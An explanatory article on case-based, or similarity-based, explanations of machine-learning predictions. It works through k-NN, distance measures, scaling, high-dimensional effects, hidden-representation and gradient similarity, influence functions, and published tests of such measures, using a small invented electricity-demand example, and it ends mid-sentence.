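# Explaining machine-learning predictions by similar training cases, and why such cases do not show which feature matters

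## Explaining a prediction by similar past cases

A machine-learning model takes a description of something and predicts a fact about it, such as the price of a house or how much electricity a city will use tomorrow. One way to explain a prediction is to show a few similar past cases and their outcomes. Researchers call this case-based, example-based or similarity-based explanation, and mostly use the names interchangeably. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an explanation for why an image classifier labels a picture a cat: "because similar images I saw in the past were also cat".

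Real explanations can be worded more elaborately. Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, quotes two from user studies. In one, from a system that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, the reader learns that the training data included ten people identical to someone named Iliana, and that six of them reoffended. In the other, a car-insurance customer reads about Claire, a previous customer aged 38 with 18 years of driving experience, who had one accident in the following year.

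A training record, or case, is one past example that the model learned from, consisting of its feature values and its known outcome. A feature is one input variable, such as temperature or income. The query is the new input whose prediction somebody wants to understand. The prediction is the model's output for that input. Finding records that resemble the query requires a similarity measure, a rule that scores how alike two inputs are. Many similarity measures are distances, which are small when the inputs are alike.

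Take a forecast of electricity demand from temperature T and humidity H. The numbers are invented, and small enough to check by hand.

| T | H | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 68 | 48 |
| 29 | 69 | 49 |
| 31 | 71 | 51 |
| 32 | 72 | 52 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 |

The query is a day with T = 30 and H = 70. The two most similar past days had temperatures of 29 and 31 degrees and demands of 49 and 51. An explanation by similar cases would cite these two days and say that the forecast is 50 because that is their average demand.

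### Neighbours that make the forecast and neighbours that come afterwards

The k-nearest-neighbours method (k-NN) forecasts in exactly this way. It stores the training records and does nothing more until a query arrives. It then computes the distance from the query to every record, keeps the k closest (the nearest neighbours) and averages their outcomes. If the outcome is a category, it predicts the most common category among the neighbours. With k = 2 and ordinary straight-line distance, the forecast for (30, 70) is 50. With k = 4 it is still 50, because the days at 28 and 32 degrees balance each other. With k = 6 it falls to 45, because the average now includes the two cool days, each with the same weight as a warm day. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes a common refinement, a weighted average in which closer records count for more. This would not change the forecast for k = 2, because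 both neighbours are equally far from the query.

A k-NN model computes its forecast directly from the neighbours. Once the model has picked the two records by comparing distances, anyone who has them and the averaging rule can recalculate the forecast of 50. If demand on the 31-degree day had been 61, the forecast would have been 55. The explanation is therefore faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output.

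Training a neural network on the same six records adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the known demands. After that, a forecast needs only the weights, so the network would return the same number for (30, 70) even if all six records were deleted. Explaining the forecast by similar cases requires a separate search for them, which is why the literature calls such explanations post hoc. A search that compares only T and H returns the days at 29 and 31 degrees whether the network forecast 50 or 75.

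Dodge thinks this mismatch is close to disqualifying, and conjectures that explaining predictions by similar cases is a bad idea unless the model is k-NN or something like it. Such models are rare. Dodge estimates from a 2021 chart by Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, that k-NN accounts for at most 3.3 per cent of submissions. In an earlier study of reoffending predictions, Dodge and colleagues found that for 16 per cent of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label, so the similar cases contradicted the prediction they were meant to support. This cannot happen with a k-NN model that chooses between two labels by a majority vote of the neighbours.

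There is a reasonable defence of the practice, though, which depends on what one wants from an explanation. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, repeat an older distinction between transparency (how a system reached its answer) and justification (why the answer is a good one). Their example is a network that predicts house prices. A k-NN search runs alongside it over the same data, using feature weights extracted from the network, and returns comparable houses whose prices lie near the predicted one. Keane and Kenny require that the network be reasonably accurate, that the extracted weights match what it computes, and that the user know enough about houses to relate the retrieved ones to the query.

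Dodge holds that similar cases merely describe a decision and do not even justify it, which seems too strong. If demand changes smoothly with the weather, two past days with similar weather and demands of 49 and 51 are a reason to expect about 50. But they are evidence about demand, and would support a forecast of 50 equally well if a different model or a person had made it.

### Attributions, counterfactuals and prototypes

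Several other kinds of explanation look similar or compete for the same job, and they answer different questions.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines feature attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. Many attribution methods satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction minus a baseline. Suppose the baseline is 45, the average demand over the six records. The forecast of 50 then leaves 5 to divide, and an attribution might give 3 to temperature and 2 to humidity, though the split depends on the model and the method. Unlike a list of similar days, the attribution scores temperature and humidity and includes no past days.

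A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the query that would alter the output. Suppose the grid operator starts a reserve plant whenever the forecast exceeds 45, and wants to know what change in the day's values would keep the plant off. For the k-NN model with k = 2, the values would have to fall just below T = 24.5 and H = 64.5. The query would then be closer to the 20-degree day than to the 29-degree day, so its two neighbours would be the 20-degree and 28-degree days, and the forecast would drop to 44. No recorded day has those values. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes the counterfactual in its usual form as an imaginary case that is close to the query but has a different output.

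*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) takes its counterfactual from real data, using the nearest training record whose label differs from the predicted one. With "above 45" and "45 or below" as the labels, that record is the 20-degree day with a demand of 40. Such a counterfactual is easy to confuse with a similar case because both are training records found by nearest-neighbour search. But a similar case is meant to support the prediction, while the counterfactual shows where the prediction would change.

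A prototype is a typical member of a class. The 29-degree day could serve as the prototype for high-demand days because it sits in the middle of the warm group. It would remain the prototype if the query moved to (32, 72), but the nearest neighbours would change. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* treats finding prototypes and finding similar cases as basically one task with different measures of similarity, but the difference matters to the person reading the explanation. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) say in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that developers mostly pick prototypes without consulting the model, to give an overview of a dataset or class. The paper also lists influential instances, which are the training records with the greatest effect on the trained model and need not resemble the query.

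### What it means for a feature to drive a forecast

People who ask for an explanation often want to know which feature was responsible. Because "responsible" is vague, we say instead that a feature drives a forecast if changing it, with the other features held fixed, changes the model's output.

Under this definition, both temperature and humidity drive the forecast of the k-NN model with k = 2. If humidity stays at 70 and the temperature falls from 30 to 20, the two nearest records become the days at 28 and 29 degrees, and the forecast drops from 50 to 48.5. If the temperature stays at 30 and humidity falls from 70 to 60, the forecast also drops to 48.5. Raising the temperature from 30 to 30.2 leaves the forecast at 50 because the neighbours stay the same, but temperature still counts as a driver because the definition requires only that some change in the feature changes the output.

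This test requires at least the ability to put new queries to the model. Other evidence may be weaker. Evidence identifies a feature as the driver if it rules out every model in which that feature has no effect, and a list of two similar days is unlikely to do that.

Attribution scores also do not reliably show which features drive a prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, a positive score does not in general mean that raising the feature raises the output, nor does a score of zero mean that the output ignores the feature.

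Whether a feature drives a prediction is also a fact about the model, and may have little to do with what causes demand in the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) study nearly the same quantity, the difference in a model's prediction when one feature changes from absent to present and all the others stay the same. In their example, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Ice cream sales drive the prediction, since raising the sales figure raises the predicted number of drownings, but banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings.

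Cheng and colleagues also work out when the two notions coincide. Roughly, the data must contain every relevant variable, none of the features may be an effect of the outcome, the statistical patterns in the data must match the true causal structure, and the model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly. Few forecasters can be confident that all four conditions hold, but when they do, a feature has a non-zero average effect in the model if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome.

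A feature can also have low importance for a model's predictions even though changing it in the world would have a large effect on the outcome. *FADO* (2026) constructs a small example, measuring importance with a version of SHAP. This can happen when a cause works through a second feature and the model uses the second one instead.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found a related split within feature attribution. SHAP-style scores depend on how the calculation treats the features left out of it, and Chen and colleagues argue that the right treatment depends on whether the user wants to be true to the model or true to the data. What "drives" a forecast is a question about the model. A utility needs the answer to check its forecasting software, but if it wants to reduce demand, it needs to know what causes demand.

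### From case-based reasoning to neural networks

The pattern-recognition site 37steps traces the nearest-neighbour rule to work by Fix and Hodges in 1951, with later appearances as a "proximity algorithm" (Sebestyen, 1962) and a "minimum distance classifier" (Nilsson, 1965). In 1967 Cover and Hart showed that with a very large training set, the rule's error rate stays below twice the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. This work was about prediction, and the idea that similar cases might also serve as explanations came largely from a different tradition.

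That tradition is case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by recalling a similar old one and adapting its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace it to Roger Schank's 1982 work on how reminders of earlier episodes guide human thinking. Janet Kolodner, in Schank's group at Yale, built CYRUS, which Aamodt and Plaza regard as the first such system. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts applied the approach to law in HYPO, which used precedents to construct arguments for both parties in a dispute. Cases in these systems were rich descriptions, and Aamodt and Plaza say that a row of feature values with a class attached, like each of the six weather records above, is not a typical case.

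They also give the example of a physician who sees a patient, is reminded of another from two weeks earlier, and reuses the earlier diagnosis. They assume in passing that the important symptoms prompted the memory, and not, say, the patient's hair colour. Someone who only hears about the earlier patient can't tell which it was, though the physician presumably can.

By the mid-1990s, advocates of case-based reasoning (CBR) were promoting its ability to explain its conclusions, since a CBR system could show users the prior cases behind them. *CBR in Context* (Leake, 1996) based the approach partly on the tenet that similar problems have similar solutions, and contrasted it with neural networks, which could not explain their decisions. The obvious next step was to use similar past cases to explain a neural network's predictions.

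In 1999 two groups, apparently independently, used similar past cases to explain a neural network's predictions. At the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Shin and Park paired a network with a case-based system over the same data. The network made the predictions, and the retrieved cases served as explanations. In Los Angeles, Caruana and colleagues worked with a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. According to Keane and Kenny, Caruana's group compared patients by their hidden representations, the vectors of numbers into which a network turns its inputs before computing its outputs. For a new patient, the method computed the distance between that patient's vector and the vector of every patient in the training data, and presented the closest patients as the explanatory cases. Similarity therefore depended partly on how the network represented the patients.

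The paper reported no detailed results on how well this worked and no trials with users. It still became the standard reference, while the more thorough Korean experiments went largely unread outside their own field. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) credits Caruana and colleagues with the suggestion and calls it "explanation by example". *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) applies the same form of explanation to language models and studies how to choose a set of one to 25 training examples to show in support of an output.

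## Euclidean distance and its variants

Caruana's group compared patients by their hidden representations. A simpler method is to compare the feature values themselves, and Poché and colleagues give Euclidean distance as one of the simplest ways to do it. For a query x and a training record y with m features, the formula is

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j-y_j)^2}$$

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance used in the electricity example. The query (30, 70) is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 away from the 29-degree day and 14.1 away from the 20-degree day. The formula gives a one-unit difference the same weight in every feature, so one degree of temperature counts as much as one point of humidity.

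Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}|x_j-y_j|$$

Euclidean distance squares the differences, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total. For example, a day at (33, 73) differs from the query by 3 in both features, and a day at (35, 70) differs by 5 in temperature alone. The first day is nearer by Euclidean distance (4.2 against 5.0), but the second is nearer by Manhattan distance (5 against 6). Choosing between the two formulas therefore means deciding whether a single gap of five should count for more than two gaps of three.

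### Units and scaling

Suppose the forecaster records air pressure instead of humidity. The query is a day at 30 °C and 101,000 pascals. Record A is a day at 10 °C and 101,010 pascals, and record B is a day at 29 °C and 101,100 pascals. Most people would pick B as the more similar day, but in pascals A is √(20² + 10²) = 22.4 away from the query and B is √(1² + 100²) = 100.0 away, so A is the nearest neighbour. In hectopascals (units of 100 pascals), the pressure differences shrink to 0.1 and 1, the distances become 20.0 and 1.4, and B is the nearest neighbour.

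Suppose demand was 30 on day A and 49 on day B, and changing a feature's unit makes B the nearest day instead of A. A k-NN model with k = 1 would then change its forecast from 30 to 49. A neural network's forecast would stay the same, and only the day cited to explain it would change.

The usual remedy is to divide each difference by some measure of how much the feature varies. Standardised Euclidean distance uses the standard deviation s_j of each feature over the training records:

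$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{x_j-y_j}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

With standard deviations of, say, 8 °C and 800 pascals, A is 2.5 away and B is 0.18 away. Switching to hectopascals doesn't change these distances, because the pressure differences and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor. The assumption is now that a difference of one standard deviation matters equally in every feature. This is easier to defend than treating one degree as equal to one pascal, but a feature unrelated to demand still counts as much as temperature.

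Another option is to divide by the range, the largest recorded value minus the smallest. In *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, Wilson and Martinez (1997) warn that a single extreme value can distort this scaling. If nearly all values lie between 0 and 10 but one is 50, most scaled differences are below 0.2, and the feature has little effect on the distance. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the problem.

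Even after scaling, features rarely contribute equally to the distance. Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated features with differently shaped distributions and computed the average absolute difference between two records. With 500 records and range scaling, the average was 0.49 for a feature with two separate peaks and 0.09 for a heavily skewed one. Dividing by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) reversed the order, giving 0.50 for the two-peaked feature and 1.49 for the skewed one. Dividing by the standard deviation gave the most similar averages, 1.06 and 0.77.

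How much this affects predictions varies. *EasyClassifier* (2026) compared six distances in k-NN models on ten real datasets and found no significant difference between them after suitable scaling, though the result was borderline (p = 0.053). Without scaling, the Euclidean model fell to 67.4 per cent on a wine dataset, while a model using another distance still reached 95.8 per cent.

Scaling can also reduce accuracy. *Mathematical Formulation and Comparative Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026), which predicts how suitable land is for growing maize, reports that range scaling lowered the accuracy of k-NN from 96.7 to 93.9 per cent. Wilson and Martinez suggest that this can happen when an important feature happens to have large values, which give it useful extra weight that scaling removes.

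Two distances can produce equally accurate forecasts but select different past days as the most similar, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose a distance for an explanation.

### Correlated features

Warm days in the electricity data are also humid, and dividing each feature by its own standard deviation ignores this. Mahalanobis distance takes it into account through the covariance matrix S, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair:

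$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}S^{-1}(x-y)}$$

Van de Velden and colleagues describe an equivalent way to calculate the Mahalanobis distance that is easier to picture. It rotates the axes until the new coordinates are uncorrelated, divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation, and takes the ordinary Euclidean distance.

Humidity is exactly temperature plus 40 on all six days of the electricity example, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. The illustration below uses four other invented days, with the same query of (30, 70).

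| T | H | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 73 | 4.24 | 1.06 |
| 25 | 65 | 7.07 | 1.77 |
| 30 | 68 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| 28 | 70 | 2.00 | 1.46 |

Both features have a variance of 8.5, and their covariance is 7.5 (dividing by four, the number of days). The variance is 16 along the diagonal on which temperature and humidity rise together and 1 across it. Mahalanobis distance therefore divides a difference along the diagonal by 4 and leaves a difference across it unchanged. The day at (33, 73), which lies on the diagonal through the query, moves from third place to first. Standardised Euclidean distance would have kept the original order because the two features have equal standard deviations.

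Under Mahalanobis distance, a day that was three degrees warmer and three points more humid than the query counts as more similar than a day with exactly the query's temperature and slightly drier air. The formula gives less weight to differences in directions where the data vary a lot, on the assumption that they matter less there. But it does not use the outcome. In the original six records, demand is the average of temperature and humidity. If the same rule holds for the new days, the right forecast for the query is 50, and demand was 53 on the day that Mahalanobis distance ranks first and 49 on the two days that Euclidean distance ranks first. Mahalanobis distance does worse here because demand changes along the diagonal on which it discounts differences.

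### Cosine similarity and feature weights

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j y_j^2}}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the inputs are alike. It assumes that only the proportions between the features matter, which is a poor assumption for weather. A day at (15, 35) has a cosine of 1 with the query (30, 70), although it was 15 degrees cooler. The result also depends on where zero is on the temperature scale. In kelvin, the day at (29, 69) would be more similar to the query than the day at (15, 35).

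The assumption makes more sense for text. Search systems turn a passage into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Lopez Fune (2026) notes in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* that the vector's length may reflect things unrelated to meaning, such as word frequency.

A feature-weighted distance makes the importance of each feature explicit:

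$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_j\,(x_j-y_j)^2}$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives Euclidean distance, and setting each weight to 1/s_j² gives the standardised version. Other weights can come from a subject expert or from the trained model. The choice of weights can change the answer completely. For example, with a weight of 1 for temperature and 0 for humidity, the day at (30, 68) is at distance 0 from the query, so it counts as identical.

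### Records with numbers and categories

Many records contain categories as well as numbers. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, worked with data on 127 people in Dublin pubs. Their system predicts from a person's weight, gender, last meal, hours of drinking and units of alcohol whether the person is over the drink-driving limit, and explains the prediction with an earlier case. It computes similarity as a weighted average over the features:

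$$\mathrm{Sim}(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{sim}_j(x_j,y_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For a categorical feature, sim_j is 1 if the two values match and 0 if they differ. For a numeric feature, it is 1 minus the ratio of the absolute difference to the feature's range.

Suppose the query is an 80 kg man who has had 6 units of alcohol and a snack. The first candidate is a 70 kg man with 8 units and no meal, and the second is a 55 kg man with 10 units and a snack. These people and the ranges below are invented, and hours of drinking are left out. If weight spans 50 kg and alcohol spans 20 units, the first man scores 1 for gender, 0.8 for weight, 0.9 for alcohol and 0 for the meal, which averages 0.68 with equal feature weights. The second scores 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which averages 0.83, so he is the more similar case even though he is 25 kg lighter than the man in the query.

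That result comes mostly from the meal, where no meal and a snack count as completely different. In an earlier version of the work, *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, Bridge and Cummins (2005) propose a finer rule for categories with a natural order. They order the meals as none, snack, lunch and full meal, and give neighbouring values a similarity of 2/3 and values two steps apart 1/3. This raises the first man's average to 0.84 and makes him the more similar case.

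The same construction appears in statistics as Gower's coefficient (Gower, 1971, *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*). Gower worked on problems like classifying organisms, where specimens are often incomplete. His coefficient averages only over the features that are known for both individuals. When a feature is recorded as present or absent and both individuals lack it, the coefficient can either count this as a match or leave the feature out of the average.

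If missing values are skipped, a record that contains only a matching gender gets a similarity of 1, so it is chosen as an explanation ahead of a complete record that differs slightly in weight. Wilson and Martinez describe a distance that instead treats a missing value as maximally different.

Gower's coefficient also tends to give categorical features more influence than numerical ones, because a mismatch between categories always counts as 1, while a numerical difference is usually a small fraction of the range. According to van de Velden and colleagues, a feature with five equally common categories contributes 0.8 to the average distance, against about 0.19 for a normally distributed number in a sample of 500. They correct this by dividing each feature's contribution by its average. The features then contribute equally on average, even if some are more relevant to the outcome. Gower saw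 no difficulty in adding weights to the formula but thought it harder to choose them rationally.

One way to bring in relevance is to use the recorded outcomes. The value difference metric, which Stanfill and Waltz introduced in 1986, treats two categories as close if they go with similar outcomes. In its simplest form, the distance between values u and v of a feature is

$$\mathrm{vdm}(u,v)=\sum_{c}|P(c\mid u)-P(c\mid v)|$$

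where P(c | u) is the share of training records with value u that have outcome c. Suppose the task is to recognise apples, and 60 per cent of red objects, 50 per cent of green ones and no blue ones are apples. Red and green are then 0.2 apart, and red and blue are 1.2 apart.

Wilson and Martinez combined a version of this metric for categorical features with standardised differences for numerical ones. Over 35 datasets with some categorical features, the combination averaged 83.4 per cent accuracy, against 80.1 per cent for simple matching of categories with range-scaled differences for numbers. They also extended the metric to numerical features, and gave the example of choosing fighter pilots by height. Candidates who are much too short or much too tall are both unsuitable, so it may help to count them as similar. This could well improve predictions, but a very tall applicant would probably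 want to know why the most similar past applicant was very short.

### Nearest neighbours among many features

The examples so far have only a few features. With many features, the nearest record may be hardly closer than the farthest.

To see why, take records whose features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It is easiest to work with the squared distance, which ranks the records in the same order. It is a sum with one term, (x_j − y_j)², for each feature. Each term has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180, so with m features the squared distance has a mean of m/6 and a standard deviation of √(7m/180). The mean grows in proportion to m, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Dividing the second by the first gives

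$$\frac{\sqrt{7m/180}}{m/6}\approx\frac{1.18}{\sqrt{m}}$$

which is 0.84 for 2 features and 0.12 for 100. Lopez Fune derives the general result for the unsquared distance, whose relative spread is about half as large. With 100 uniform features, the average distance is about 4.1 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so most pairs of records are between 3.6 and 4.6 apart.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a much broader version in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* If the number of records is fixed and the relative variance of the distance (or of some fixed power of it) shrinks to zero as the number of features grows, the ratio of the farthest record's distance to the nearest record's converges to 1. The features need not be independent or identically distributed. In a simulation with a million uniform records, the farthest record was about ten million times as far away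 as the nearest with one feature, but only four times as far with 20. They also tested about 13,500 real images, each described by 64 numbers. For 15 per cent of the queries, at least half of the images were within three times the distance of the nearest one.

In such data, one record is still the nearest and can truthfully be called "the most similar", but the difference between its distance and the next record's may be smaller than the thermometer's error. Lopez Fune points out that the first and second neighbours can swap places whenever a disturbance changes their scores by more than the gap between them, so a correction in the last decimal could make an explanation cite a different day.

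Switching to cosine similarity does not help in general, because the cosines between random vectors with many independent features centred on zero are mostly close to 0. Some records also become hubs, which are among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of queries, so an operator who asks about many different days might keep getting the same past day as the explanation.

The contrast between near and far records depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly how many numbers it would take to describe their variation, and not on the number of features alone. Beyer and colleagues generated records with up to 100 features, computing all of a record's features from the same two random numbers, and the contrast stayed about as high as with two features. In another simulation, every feature was correlated with every other, but the contrast collapsed almost as fast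 as with independent features, so correlation alone was not enough to preserve it.

Nearest neighbours also remain meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one. Beyer and colleagues say the proper answer is then the whole cluster, since the order within it means little. An explanation could accurately place the query with a group of past cases, but not identify one of them as the most similar.

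In real data, distances often still separate near cases from far ones. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) observes that k-NN models stay reasonably accurate on many datasets with many features, although their predictions would be random if all distances had become equal. It suggests low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reports that the contrast between near and far records improves as the number of records grows.

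The nearest neighbours can still be right when distances concentrate. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) treat each record as a true value plus random noise in every feature, and ask whether the record that is truly nearer also looks nearer. Noise adds about the same amount to every squared distance, so only the fluctuation in that amount can change the ranking. This fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of features. The chance of a correct ranking approaches 1 if the gap between the true squared distances grows faster than the fluctuation, and 1/2 if it grows more slowly.

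Their formula can be tried on a concrete case. Take 10,000 features, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. One record truly equals the query, and the true squared distance of another is 1,000. The observed distances will be about 141 and 145, a difference of under 3 per cent, yet the right record comes out nearer 99.7 per cent of the time. (With thousands of competing records, the chance that none of them overtakes it would be lower.)

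A small gap between distances is therefore a warning that the neighbours may be arbitrary, but it does not prove that they are. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the nearest neighbour's distance with the average distance. Anyone who presents a case as the most similar could report both distances.

### Equal importance and the meaning of a distance

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, argues that explanations by similar cases need a meaningful measure of similarity, and that default choices such as Euclidean distance typically fail to provide one. One reason is that features may differ in importance, but the default formula has no weights. The pressure example suggests that the problem is slightly worse, because the choice of units implicitly weights the features, so unscaled Euclidean distance does not even treat them equally. Standardising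 the features removes the effect of the units, but Hüllermeier's objection still applies.

He also points out that the importance of one feature may depend on the value of another. Humidity might affect electricity demand on hot days, when people use air conditioning, but not on cold ones. A single set of weights cannot express this, since the weight for humidity is the same at every temperature. A more complicated measure could, but Hüllermeier argues that a user who cannot understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. Poché and colleagues also warn that if two objects are both red and round, a person may think the colour made them similar when the model was relying on the shape.

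Hüllermeier also objects that distances often have no fixed scale, so a distance of 1.4 is hard to interpret. As he asks, "How similar is similar?" He uses a dataset of 172 mathematics journals in four quality categories. If a model puts a journal in category B, and the explanation is that a similar journal is also in B, the journal's manager may reasonably wonder whether the difference between the two is really small or big enough to have justified an A.

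A percentile would show the manager how unusual the distance is, for instance that only 1 per cent of journals are closer, but not whether a difference of that size affects the category, which is what the manager wants to know. Hüllermeier proposes analogies instead. The explanation would show the manager two journals that differ in the same way as a third journal and the manager's own, for instance by 100 articles a year, and where this difference separates an A from a B in the first pair. He calls his evidence anecdotal and did not test the idea on users.

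## Similarity as the model measures it

In the electricity example, a search that compares only temperature and humidity returns the days at 29 and 31 degrees regardless of what a trained network forecasts. It would return the same two days for an untrained network, whose weights are still random. An explanation that does not depend on the weights contains no information about how either network reached its output, so it cannot be faithful to either.

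The alternative is to compare records by what the model computes from them. The simplest way is to compare their hidden representations. Other measures compare the changes that records would make to the weights during training, or estimate how the output would differ if a record had been missing from the training data.

### Hidden representations

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new vector, and the last hidden layer feeds directly into the output. If h(x) is the vector that a chosen layer computes from x, the distance between two records is the Euclidean distance between their vectors:

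$$d_h(x,y)=\lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert$$

Cosine similarity also works here, with h(x) and h(y) in place of the feature values.

Similarity between hidden representations can depend on humidity only on hot days, which is impossible with a fixed set of feature weights. Suppose the network has a hidden layer with two numbers. The first is the temperature. The second is the humidity if the day is warmer than 25 degrees, and zero otherwise. Two days at 10 degrees with humidities of 40 and 80 then have the same representation, (10, 0), but two days at 30 degrees with the same humidities are 40 apart. On the raw feature values, the two days in each pair are 40 apart.

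Real hidden layers can have hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, so a user can't see from them why two records count as similar. Some methods do trace the similarity back to the features.

### Loss gradients

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one record. Its gradient is a vector with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradients of two records point the same way, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other.

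Write θ for the weights, ℓ for the loss and g(z) for the gradient on record z. A training step of size η on record z′ changes the loss on the query z by approximately

$$\ell(z;\theta-\eta\,g(z'))-\ell(z;\theta)\approx-\eta\,g(z)^{\top}g(z')$$

The dot product g(z)ᵀg(z′) is therefore a measure of how much training on z′ helps with z. Gradient cosine divides it by the lengths of the two gradients, so that only their directions count:

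$$\cos(g(z),g(z'))=\frac{g(z)^{\top}g(z')}{\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert g(z')\rVert}$$

Computing a loss requires an outcome, and the query doesn't have one yet. Hanawa and colleagues, who compare many of these measures, use the class that the model predicts. Using the model's prediction as the outcome doesn't work for a numerical forecast with squared error, because the loss and its gradient are then both zero. One would have to use the gradient of the forecast itself.

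### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the model's output, or its loss on the query, would change if a record had been missing from the training data. Calculating the exact change for every record requires retraining the model once for each record, with that record left out. The influence function uses calculus to approximate the change without retraining.

At the end of training, the gradients of the N records ideally cancel out, so no small change to the weights lowers the average loss. Taking out record i upsets this balance by g(z_i)/N. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Restoring the balance therefore takes a shift in the weights of about H⁻¹g(z_i)/N. Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss:

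$$\ell(z;\theta_{-i})-\ell(z;\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,g(z)^{\top}H^{-1}g(z_i)$$

Here θ₋ᵢ stands for the weights after training without record i. A large positive value means the model would do worse on the query without the record.

A very crude model with one weight, which forecasts the same demand for every day, shows how this works. Training with half the squared error as the loss sets the weight to 45, the average demand in the six records. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for each record is 45 minus its demand. For the 10-degree day, with a demand of 30, the gradient is 15, so the estimated shift from removing that record is 15/6 = 2.5 and the forecast should rise to 47.5. Retraining on the other five days gives 48. When the 29-degree day is removed instead, the estimate is 44.3 and retraining gives 44.2.

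The record with the most influence on the forecast for a warm day is thus the coldest day in the data.

The estimate is less reliable for neural networks because the Hessian is too large to invert exactly and the loss surface doesn't have the bowl shape that the derivation assumes.

### Three tests of similarity measures

Hanawa and colleagues put 14 measures through three tests, which they describe as minimal requirements for an explanation by similar cases.

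In the model randomization test, a similarity measure ranks all training records for each query twice, once with a trained network and once with a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings correlate strongly, the measure depends little on the network's training and fails the test.

The identical class test checks whether the most similar training record belongs to the class the model predicted. A similarity measure that fails this test can produce explanations like "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog".

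The identical subclass test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes of each dataset into two large ones and trained the model to distinguish only those two. For queries that the model classified correctly, the most similar record had to come from the same original class as the query. For example, if cats and frogs are both in the merged class "animal", a frog is a poor explanation for why the model classified a cat as an animal.

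The experiments used two image datasets (handwritten digits in MNIST and small photographs in CIFAR-10), two text datasets (questions in TREC and news articles in AGNews) and two tabular datasets (Vehicle, with 18 features, and Segment, with 19). The models were logistic regression and several kinds of neural network. Each experiment ran ten times with 500 queries. The table gives average success rates for nine of the measures.

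| Measure | Randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine, raw input | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
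| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |

Raw Euclidean distance must fail the randomization test because its two rankings are always the same. On the identical class test with a convolutional network, it scored 0.93 on the digits but only 0.26 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where two pictures of cats may have few pixels in common.

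Moving to the last hidden layer raises the identical class score from 0.615 to 0.880 but slightly lowers the subclass score. A network trained to separate two merged classes may discard some of the detail that distinguishes a cat from a frog, which would explain the drop. Similarity in the last layer is a good indication of which inputs the network treats alike, but it may be coarser than what a person would call similar.

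Gradient cosine does best on both class tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. They explain its success with logistic regression, where it splits into two factors:

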